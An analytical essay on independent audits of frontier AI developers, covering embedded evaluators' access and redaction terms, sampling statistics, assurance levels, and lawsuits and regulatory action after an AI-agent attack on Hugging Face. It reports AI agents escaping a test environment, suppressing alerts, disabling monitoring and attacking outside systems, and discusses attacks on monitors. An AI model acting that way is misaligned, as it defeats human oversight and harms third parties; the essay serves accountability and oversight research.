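Six METR researchers work inside Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because those banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures that have been examined for decades. He also argues that employee-level access gives the researchers as much to read as an employee has, so a small team will use most of its capacity keeping up.

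A full audit of a company takes more than a small team, but a small team can find a lot when the question is narrow. In March 2026, one METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI after two people worked for three weeks.

Apollo's six researchers will spend four months at OpenAI, or about 500 working days in total. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had 18 working days on site, up from the six days OpenAI first planned. By this measure, the new arrangement is a large improvement, even with four claims for Apollo to assess.

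Time on site also matters because assessors often discover late that they are missing data. The Hugging Face investigators noticed gaps in the data they had received, and they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, they would have written their report from the incomplete set.

### Documents, code and messages

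An assessor who has only documents depends on the company's account of itself. METR reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February report using the full text, which included five passages missing from the public version. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). These materials were enough for METR to find gaps in the argument, but because Anthropic had written the report and the answers, METR could find only problems visible in what the company had chosen to write down.

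OpenAI's November terms allow broader access. Assessors may receive "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the staff responsible. Access is "based on what each evaluation needs", so it depends on someone's judgement of those needs. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

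Those grounds are broad, because nearly everything about how a frontier developer trains a model is intellectual property, including the details that would explain why the model learned to deceive. METR's October proposal, by contrast, would ideally have given outside experimenters the training code and the company's simulation tools.

None of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale. Messages between colleagues are useful because nobody wrote them for an auditor. An assessor might read in a policy that a safety committee reviewed a model before staff began to use it, then learn from the messages that engineers had switched it on a week earlier. Slack also holds complaints about managers, legal advice and unrelated product plans, so developers have good reason to be careful about sharing it. They could address much of this by giving assessors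 only the channels on training, safety and incidents.

Anthropic says the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, with a few categories of material excluded. METR can therefore find documents it didn't know to ask for. An assessor at OpenAI instead starts with a question and receives the material both sides agree is needed to answer it. This gives OpenAI better control over its secrets, but it works badly for problems that neither side has thought of.

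### Which employees may talk

Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but does little for an engineer who wants to report a problem quietly, because the assessor must first inform her employer. METR proposed private staff interviews in October, the day before Anthropic announced its own terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

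Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for ten days in August. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing or look for the gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

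There is a good case for some rule of this kind, because people misremember, exaggerate and repeat rumours. Financial auditors also look for evidence beyond what someone told them in a meeting. But both ways of confirming the engineer's remark depend on OpenAI, which decides whether to attest and has agreed which logs Apollo can see. If the logs for August fall outside the agreement, Apollo may know about the ten days but be unable to publish them. The right to report a refusal is therefore very important, and it is worth checking Apollo's reports for any use of it.

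Von Arx thinks only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees. She values interviews because employees tell assessors what the assessors are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. That explains why the four engagements differ, but not why they fall short of Altman's pledge. "Employee-like" access can be judged against what OpenAI's employees can see, and Anthropic had published a working example a month earlier. OpenAI may still keep its promise to deepen access over time, starting with the planned Transluce follow-up.

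### The dismissals at OpenAI

Shortly before these terms appeared, OpenAI fired three researchers who had worked closely with outsiders. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and Jasmine Wang worked on alignment. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the three had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures.

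The researchers gave their account on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

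OpenAI answered the next day in a note that appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI referred to a breach "beyond what’s outlined in the letter" and insisted that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said it usually keeps employment matters private and did not describe the breach.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons, and companies do have to act when staff mishandle secrets. But the effect on audits is much the same either way. An OpenAI employee deciding how frankly to answer an assessor's question now knows that three colleagues who dealt with outsiders lost their jobs, but doesn't know what they did wrong.

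The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz, who is openly critical of the company, calls this an early test of whether it means what it says about welcoming such work. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The list of approved interviewees gives the people on it some of that clarity, since they could hardly get in trouble just for being interviewed, but everyone else has reason to be more cautious than before.

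### What the assessor may publish

Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei's essay. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved past that point by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.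 These replies are compatible with much of the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wants to approve some evaluators' reports, and a company that can delete anything it considers confidential may not need to approve the rest of a report.

Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing a developer's confidential information without its consent. Such clauses are normal between companies. In an audit, though, almost every new finding comes from non-public information, so a contract that defines "confidential" as "non-public" would let the developer block publication of almost all new findings.

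The terms of the two main arrangements differ on exactly this point.

| | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | What the agreed questions need |
| Withheld from the assessor | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
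| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | OpenAI approves interviewees in advance |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| The assessor's reply | May dispute a redaction in public without revealing the content | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

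Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can still remove material that falls into predefined categories. This is better than a general power to remove confidential material, because METR can point out when a deletion fits none of the categories. Their value depends on how complete the list is. According to UA.News, they include the three kinds of material that Anthropic withholds from METR, so there may be others. Anthropic later had estimates of algorithmic progress removed from METR's acceleration study, and none of those three categories obviously covers them.

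OpenAI's rule that it can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable also offers some protection, but the rule is hard to enforce because few companies would give that as their reason and unfavourable findings often rest on confidential evidence. Apollo's right to describe the effect of each redaction probably protects readers more. Apollo has also committed to two reports that set out its methods, its limitations and the questions it couldn't assess.

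Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a September letter: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Anthropic's terms for METR largely meet the first two conditions. Retaliation is harder to prevent by contract, because a developer that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator when the agreement ends.

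### Reasons for withholding material

Developers withhold material to protect trade secrets, keep their systems secure and avoid spreading dangerous methods. These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy for different lengths of time.

Trade secrets cause the most trouble, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and essential to judging risk. For example, a rival would like to copy how a developer rewards a model during training, and an assessor needs the same information to explain why the model cheats. Developers also argue that leaks would speed up their competitors and so make everyone less safe. That may be true, but a company can make this argument about almost anything it finds profitable to hide. Trade secrets in AI lose their value quickly, so a contract could require the company to release most redacted passages after a year or two unless it gives a new reason to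 withhold them.

According to Reuters, the companies worry that embedded evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. One proposed remedy would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would have few drawbacks if it applied only to individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR could not work inside Anthropic and also assess OpenAI, and very few bodies could replace it. Another proposal would have the developer's employees observe the evaluators. That might catch somebody copying files, but it would also rule out private interviews.

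Assessors can reduce the risk of leaks by restricting access to confidential material. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that METR keeps from most of its own staff. Even so, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

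Security is a stronger reason to withhold material, but usually a temporary one. If an assessor finds a way around the system that monitors a company's AI agents, publishing a description could help an attacker, or perhaps a later model trained on the text. Once the company has fixed the fault, there is little reason to keep the description secret. Instructions that help someone build a weapon are an exception because they stay dangerous.

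UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges a tension between openness about methods and limiting the replication of concerning capabilities, though it notes that the tension is weaker for harmless measurements such as public benchmarks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators default to maximum transparency. It argues that readers need precise details to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure and whether its conditions resemble real ones. A reader who learns only that a model "scored below the threshold" can judge neither. In most cases, an assessor could publish the test's design, the number of attempts and the scoring rule while withholding the dangerous questions.

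Technology may help with part of the problem. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a sealed computing environment. The setup is meant to hide the model's secrets from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, while the hardware produces a signed record of the code that ran.

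The pilot fell short of this in two ways. Some of Google's proprietary code remained in the system, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect it. Google's own services also signed and verified the record, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of its check on the company. The sealed environment added less than 5% to the computing cost, according to Nvidia's measurements. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. Even a perfect version would protect only tests on a model and would not give an assessor access to what engineers said to each other.

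### What a marked redaction preserves

Suppose an assessor runs ten attacks on a developer's monitoring system and the system catches nine. The developer says that describing the tenth attack would reveal a trade secret and asks the assessor to remove it from the report. If the assessor removes it without saying so, the report will describe nine attacks, all of them caught. Readers will believe that the system never failed, even though every sentence left in the report is true.

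If the assessor marks the deletion, readers at least know that there was a tenth attack. If the assessor also notes that the missing result makes the monitor look worse, readers know which way to adjust their view of the monitor. Neither note reveals how the attack worked. Larkfield will also probably redact less if deletions are marked, because journalists and customers will ask what was removed.

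The reader still can't check the missing evidence and has to trust someone who has seen it. METR has sometimes checked the redacted material in Anthropic's own reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted original and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. In the 2025 pilot, METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's finding is much stronger evidence than Anthropic's assurance that it removed only what it had to, though METR could judge only the passages that Anthropic had chosen to write.

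An assessor can mark only the gaps it knows about. If the Hugging Face investigators had not noticed that transcripts were missing, they would not have marked the gap in their report. Broad access and honest redaction therefore depend on each other. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that every evaluation state its scope, methods and review arrangements, the auditor's identity and resources, and how the auditor protected the integrity of the process. With this information, a reader could often guess where the unmarked gaps are.

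A company's comments can also change a report in ways that readers cannot see. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Companies often catch real mistakes in a draft, so forbidding their comments would be unwise. But moving a finding from the first page to the twentieth can change what most people take from a report, and unlike a redaction, the move is not marked in the text. Assessors could publish a list of the company's requests and how they responded to each, with confidential information removed.

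## What a finding supports, and what outsiders can enforce

Suppose an outside firm audits how the staff of Larkfield, the invented developer, use the company's model Alder. Staff and their AI agents ran 100 million sessions between April and June. The firm picks 3,000 at random, reads them all, and finds none in which Alder did something harmful that nobody had asked for. Larkfield truthfully announces that independent auditors found no failures, but the 100 million sessions could still include 100,000 failures.

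### What 3,000 clean sessions establish

If a share p of all sessions contains a failure, a random session is clean with probability 1 − p, and 3,000 random sessions are all clean with probability (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Dividing 3 by the number of sessions read gives nearly the same answer. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, a sample of this size would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. In 100 million sessions, 0.1% is 100,000 failures. That is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to 1,000 failures, the firm would have to read 300,000 sessions and find no failures.

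The calculation assumes that readers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, the ceiling doubles to 0.2%. The calculation also treats all failures alike, although a deleted test file matters much less than an attack on another company. If a single coordinated attack accounted for 700 sessions out of the 100 million, roughly the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack, the sample would have only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

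An average can also hide a higher risk in a small group of sessions. If only 30 of the 3,000 sessions involved agents with permission to change live systems, the upper bound for those agents is about 9.5%, nearly a hundred times the overall figure. An auditor most concerned about those agents should sample more of their sessions and report the result separately.

None of these figures can be reliably applied to Larkfield's customers. The staff mostly use Alder to write code, with software that Larkfield controls. A customer may connect Alder to a payment system and let it work overnight unsupervised, and it might fail more or less often under those conditions. If the sample included some sessions of every kind that customers run, the auditor could give more weight to the most common kinds, but reweighting can't account for tasks that never appear in the sample.

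A bad finding supports a broader conclusion than a clean one. If the firm had found one session in which Alder disabled a monitor, it would have disproved a claim that Alder never does so, however small the sample. Narrow audits are therefore much better at exposing problems than at ruling them out.

### When a finding expires

If Larkfield replaces Alder with a new version on 1 July, the 3,000 sessions remain an accurate record of the previous three months but become weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. A developer can also change a system in ways that a customer might not notice. Brundage and colleagues point out that it may send some users' requests to a different model, perhaps only at certain times of day, or give the system a memory of past conversations.

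They therefore want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, along with the changes that would require a new review. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements for its approval must seek a change to that approval. Governance and safety culture change more slowly than models, so auditors would need to review them only once or twice a year.

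Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate. A strict rule could cancel Larkfield's certificate every week, while a loose one might never cancel it. One compromise would be to repeat a small, fixed set of tests after every change and order a full review if the results changed. But a new tool might create a danger that the fixed tests don't measure, so adding a tool should probably trigger a review even if the results stay the same.

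### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors also differ in how much they check for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a finding deserves. The dates and costs below are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks or months, with its filters on and off; some documents and interviews | Most of what the company says, including that it has disclosed its other models | Feasible now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
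| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months; samples of test logs, compute records and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Expected by mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Anything in the company, over several years, with full access to its models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
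| AAL-4, very high | The same, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tests of hardware for tampering | That nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers of the checks didn't know about | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor relies mainly on the company's word, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's own tests and checking that the model under examination is the one customers get. This should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. It probably wouldn't catch a company determined to hide a training run, because the auditor sees only samples and assumes good faith.

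AAL-3 audits are meant to detect hidden training runs, which requires a complete and trustworthy account of the company's compute. Ansari found that governments still rely on developers to report their own compute. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat. The estimated dates for both levels depended on significant investment starting soon, so they are closer to targets than forecasts.

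A higher assurance level doesn't mean a better result, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. When people repeat a careful conclusion made at a low level, they can easily leave out its limits. In an example AAL-1 conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, an auditor evaluated a system through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. If a salesperson leaves out the three weeks and the API, a customer will hear that the system can't help with cyberattacks.

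Recent assessments don't fit neatly into one level. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which used API access and a version without the usual guardrails, looks like AAL-1. METR's current access at Anthropic has much in common with AAL-2. METR also takes no payment from Anthropic, which the scale requires only from AAL-3 up, but it doesn't have the access to everything that AAL-3 requires. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, although OpenAI approves the interviewees in advance. Because the scale combines time, access and independence, a reader learns more from each of these than from a single level.

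### False statements, broken commitments, breaches of law and other harm

An audit may reveal a serious problem without giving outsiders any way to make the developer fix it. Suppose an agent that Larkfield is testing gets onto the internet and destroys a dental supplier's records. The options open to the supplier or a regulator depend partly on what Larkfield said beforehand.

| What Larkfield had published | What it may have done wrong | What somebody would have to show |
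|---|---|---|
| "We test all our models in isolated environments." | Made a false statement | The environment was not isolated |
| "An outside firm will check the isolation before every test." | Broken a commitment | No firm checked it before this test |
| Nothing about tests, but the law requires it to report serious incidents within 15 days | Broken the law | The law covers this incident, and Larkfield did not report it in time |
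| Nothing relevant | Caused harm outside any promise | Larkfield was careless, or its tests put the public at unreasonable risk |

One event can fall into several of these categories, but a slight change in a company's wording can take it out of one. Suppose Larkfield had written, "We test all the models *we release* in isolated environments," and the agent ran on Birch, a model that Larkfield uses only internally. The statement would then be true, so the supplier would have to prove carelessness, which usually takes longer and requires more evidence from inside the company. An auditor who used that sentence to set an audit's scope would not have examined Birch's test environment.

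OpenAI has already had a dispute over wording of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that the model had reached the "high risk" threshold but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

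California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so the meaning of that passage could decide whether OpenAI broke the law. An auditor could establish which safeguards existed on the release date. But if the text supports two readings, the auditor can only report the result under each, and a court may have to choose between them. It would have been much cheaper for OpenAI to ask an auditor, before publishing the framework, what evidence would show that it had broken each promise.

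### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that are not specific to AI, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, after ignoring or missing signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from the test environment. If the state proves this, it will have shown that the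 assurances were false or misleading.

The complaint's opening paragraphs also accuse OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies". Unlike a published safety framework, an internal policy may never have been public, in which case people can't have relied on it. But a company that breaks its own rules will struggle to defend telling people it has strict controls. These paragraphs rely on OpenAI's assurances, its conduct and its admissions to the state, and cite no auditor's finding.

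Several states made a more specific criticism in an August letter to OpenAI, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated. An auditor could have checked this before the test began if the environment had been in the audit's scope.

California's nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI has said about safety. A public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing qualifies because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. But the state has to persuade a court to weigh the risks and benefits of AI testing, which is harder than deciding whether a statement was true.

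According to the complaint, OpenAI reported more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to the attorney general's office. IBTimes UK cautions that not all of these were confirmed cyberattacks. Legal powers don't guarantee access to the records. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. An assessor already working inside a company may get such records sooner, if the agreed scope includes them.

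OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has made an extensive effort to understand and address what its models did. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The suit may also affect what developers publish. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cites OpenAI research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less, but Bonta also criticises the company for a lack of transparency, so silence would carry legal risks too. Courts could encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for companies that promptly disclose a problem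 and fix it.

Bonta may be able to use a third kind of promise, a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with him when it restructured in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting, the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This is easier to check than a general assurance of safety, because an auditor could ask for the committee's review of each model.

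### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened the investigation in the summer. The agency is examining whether the companies have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

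US law treats deception and unfairness as different wrongs. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. So an exaggerated account of an audit could be deceptive even if nobody gets hurt, and offering a dangerous product could be unfair even if the company never advertised it as safe.

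The FTC's demands fit both theories. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents about incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials. Investigators can therefore compare what each company told the public with what its staff knew. The agency reportedly also plans to take testimony from top executives. According to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, as of 1 October the agency had not said whether it had found violations or what action might follow.

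The FTC also plans to ask METR for information, according to a CBS report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). This could save the agency a lot of work, because METR's researchers have already studied some of the relevant systems. But if developers expect an assessor's notes to end up with a regulator, they may agree to narrower assessments or tell their staff to say less. It would help if contracts or laws settled in advance which of an assessor's records a regulator can obtain and who will protect the trade secrets in them.

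### What the penalties amount to

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A developer can incur it by failing to follow its own framework, failing to report an incident, or making a false statement that the law forbids. The penalty is small for a company that can spend far more on a single training run. A public finding that the company broke its commitments may cost it more in lost customers.

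In its suit against OpenAI, California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million people reached by a misleading statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change could matter more than any penalty, particularly if the court appointed someone to check that OpenAI obeyed it.

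The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also demand access to evaluate a model itself, and can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer for refusing access without first proving what the developer was hiding.

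Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits starting in 2028, and skipping one will break the law. If Larkfield skipped an audit, the state wouldn't have to prove that any of its models was dangerous.

States can also sue over harm to users. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, includes claims of deception, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Strict liability can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of deploying a product that encourages self-harm and violence while falsely assuring users that it was safe. The other claims could still succeed if Florida failed to prove that those assurances were false.

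In a case like Florida's, an audit report could help either side, unless it covered only how OpenAI's engineers use agents. If auditors had warned OpenAI about the danger, the state could use the report to show that the company knew. If they had tested the relevant safeguards and found them good, OpenAI could use it to show that it had taken care.

### What customers, insurers and investors can do

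A published audit report usually gives a customer no rights, but the customer can get them by writing the report's findings into a contract. A hospital that buys Alder could require Larkfield to supply the version the auditors examined, keep the same safeguards switched on, and give 30 days' notice of any change that would invalidate the finding. It could also require the right to end the contract without penalty if the finding expires. The hospital could then enforce these terms itself, without waiting for an attorney general to act.

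Governments have more power to negotiate than small customers because they buy for many agencies at once. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, with stricter requirements for fields such as health and defence. A government could also reject an audit that didn't cover the version it was buying.

An insurer can use a finding to set a price if the finding covers the risk being insured. Suppose the hospital expects to run a million sessions a year, and a failure costs $2,000 on average. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the expected loss would be $2 million a year. But the 0.1% ceiling comes from sessions run by Larkfield's own staff, so the insurer can't assume it holds for a hospital. The insurer could pay for a new sample from hospitals, charge more to cover the uncertainty, or exclude failures by the model from the policy. An exclusion could leave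 the hospital with an uninsured loss even though its supplier had passed an audit.

According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer these requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for better audits, since they would lose money on risks the audits missed.

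Investors can ask for more than the public gets. Before one company buys another, the buyer's advisers often read sensitive documents in a secure "clean room" and report back without passing on the secrets. A large investor in Larkfield could ask for its own experts to read the full audit report under the same arrangement. It could also make part of its investment conditional on Larkfield fixing the faults in the report. How much this helps the public depends on the investor's interests, because an investor will notice a fault that might lose Larkfield a major contract but may overlook a small chance of a disaster for everyone else.

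All three groups also need a way to hold the auditor responsible for bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would inspect audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, citing evidence that signing improved results in financial auditing. A public register would show each developer's policies, its lead auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions, so that a customer could see whether a finding was still valid.

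### Commitments as something to enforce

Supporters of published safety frameworks argue that the frameworks give regulators something to enforce. California's suit partly supports this, because when a developer says it has constant oversight, the state can check that factual claim against the company's records. SB 53 goes further by making it unlawful for a developer to break its published framework, even if nobody was misled.

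The argument is much weaker for vague promises, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests. It is also weaker for ordinary harms, because SB 53's requirements for frameworks concern catastrophic risks, which Fortune describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A framework could meet those requirements without covering an agent that destroys a dental supplier's records.

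Regulators do not always need a commitment either, because public nuisance, negligence and strict liability let them act on harm that the developer never promised to prevent. But a state that uses these laws has to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done, in a field with few settled standards. If Larkfield had promised that a named officer would confirm in writing that a test environment was isolated, the state could ask for the document. Specific commitments are valuable mainly because they make violations easier to prove, and an audit can supply much of the proof before anyone goes to court.

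### Narrow audits and unearned credibility

Critics argue nearly the opposite, that narrow audits give developers credibility they haven't earned. OpenAI's response to the California suit gives this argument some support. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company's spokesman pointed out that it had commissioned and published an independent report on the Hugging Face attack. That report is relevant to whether OpenAI was open about the attack, but it can't settle an allegation about 80 incidents because the investigators examined only one.

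Yet the same report also made OpenAI's position harder by revealing that about 700 agents had joined the attack, a figure that now appears in coverage of the state's allegations. Without the investigation, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the attack. The critics' argument applies much more to clean findings than to bad ones. People are tempted to assume a clean finding covers the whole company, but evidence of a serious fault is useful however narrow the search.

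Refusing all narrow audits would therefore throw away useful evidence. A better remedy is to hold developers to the audit's scope when they advertise the result. If Larkfield tells customers that "independent auditors found Alder safe" based on 3,000 staff sessions, the FTC or a state could argue that the advertisement is deceptive, and the scope statement would be their best evidence. If the auditor never published a scope statement, regulators would first have to find out what the auditor examined.

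### Questions to ask of a scope statement

| Question | A failure that the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Which models and versions did the auditor examine? | The model on sale passes, while nobody has examined a stronger one that the company uses internally. |
| Did the auditor test the safeguards everywhere the model runs? | The filters work in the main app but are missing from a contractor platform, as happened at Anthropic. |
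| Which dates does the finding cover, and what would cancel it? | The company uses a finding about April's version to sell July's. |
| How did the auditor choose the sample, and how much of it came from the riskiest uses? | Only 30 of 3,000 sessions involved agents that could change live systems. |
| What did the auditor accept without checking? | The company left a training run off its list, and the auditor relied on the list. |
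| Which suppliers and test environments did the auditor inspect? | A contractor's test environment has an internet connection that nobody checked, as in Irregular's tests. |
| Does the finding cover customers, resellers or modified copies? | The model behaves well for the company's staff but fails when a customer connects it to a payment system. |
| Who wrote the standard, and which version did the auditor use? | A monitor passes because the company designed it to catch only blatant attacks. |
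| What did the company refuse to show or remove from the report? | The report describes nine attacks that the monitor caught and leaves out the tenth, which succeeded. |
| Which sentence could a customer or regulator hold the company to? | The company promised "appropriate safeguards", and nobody can prove that it broke the promise. |
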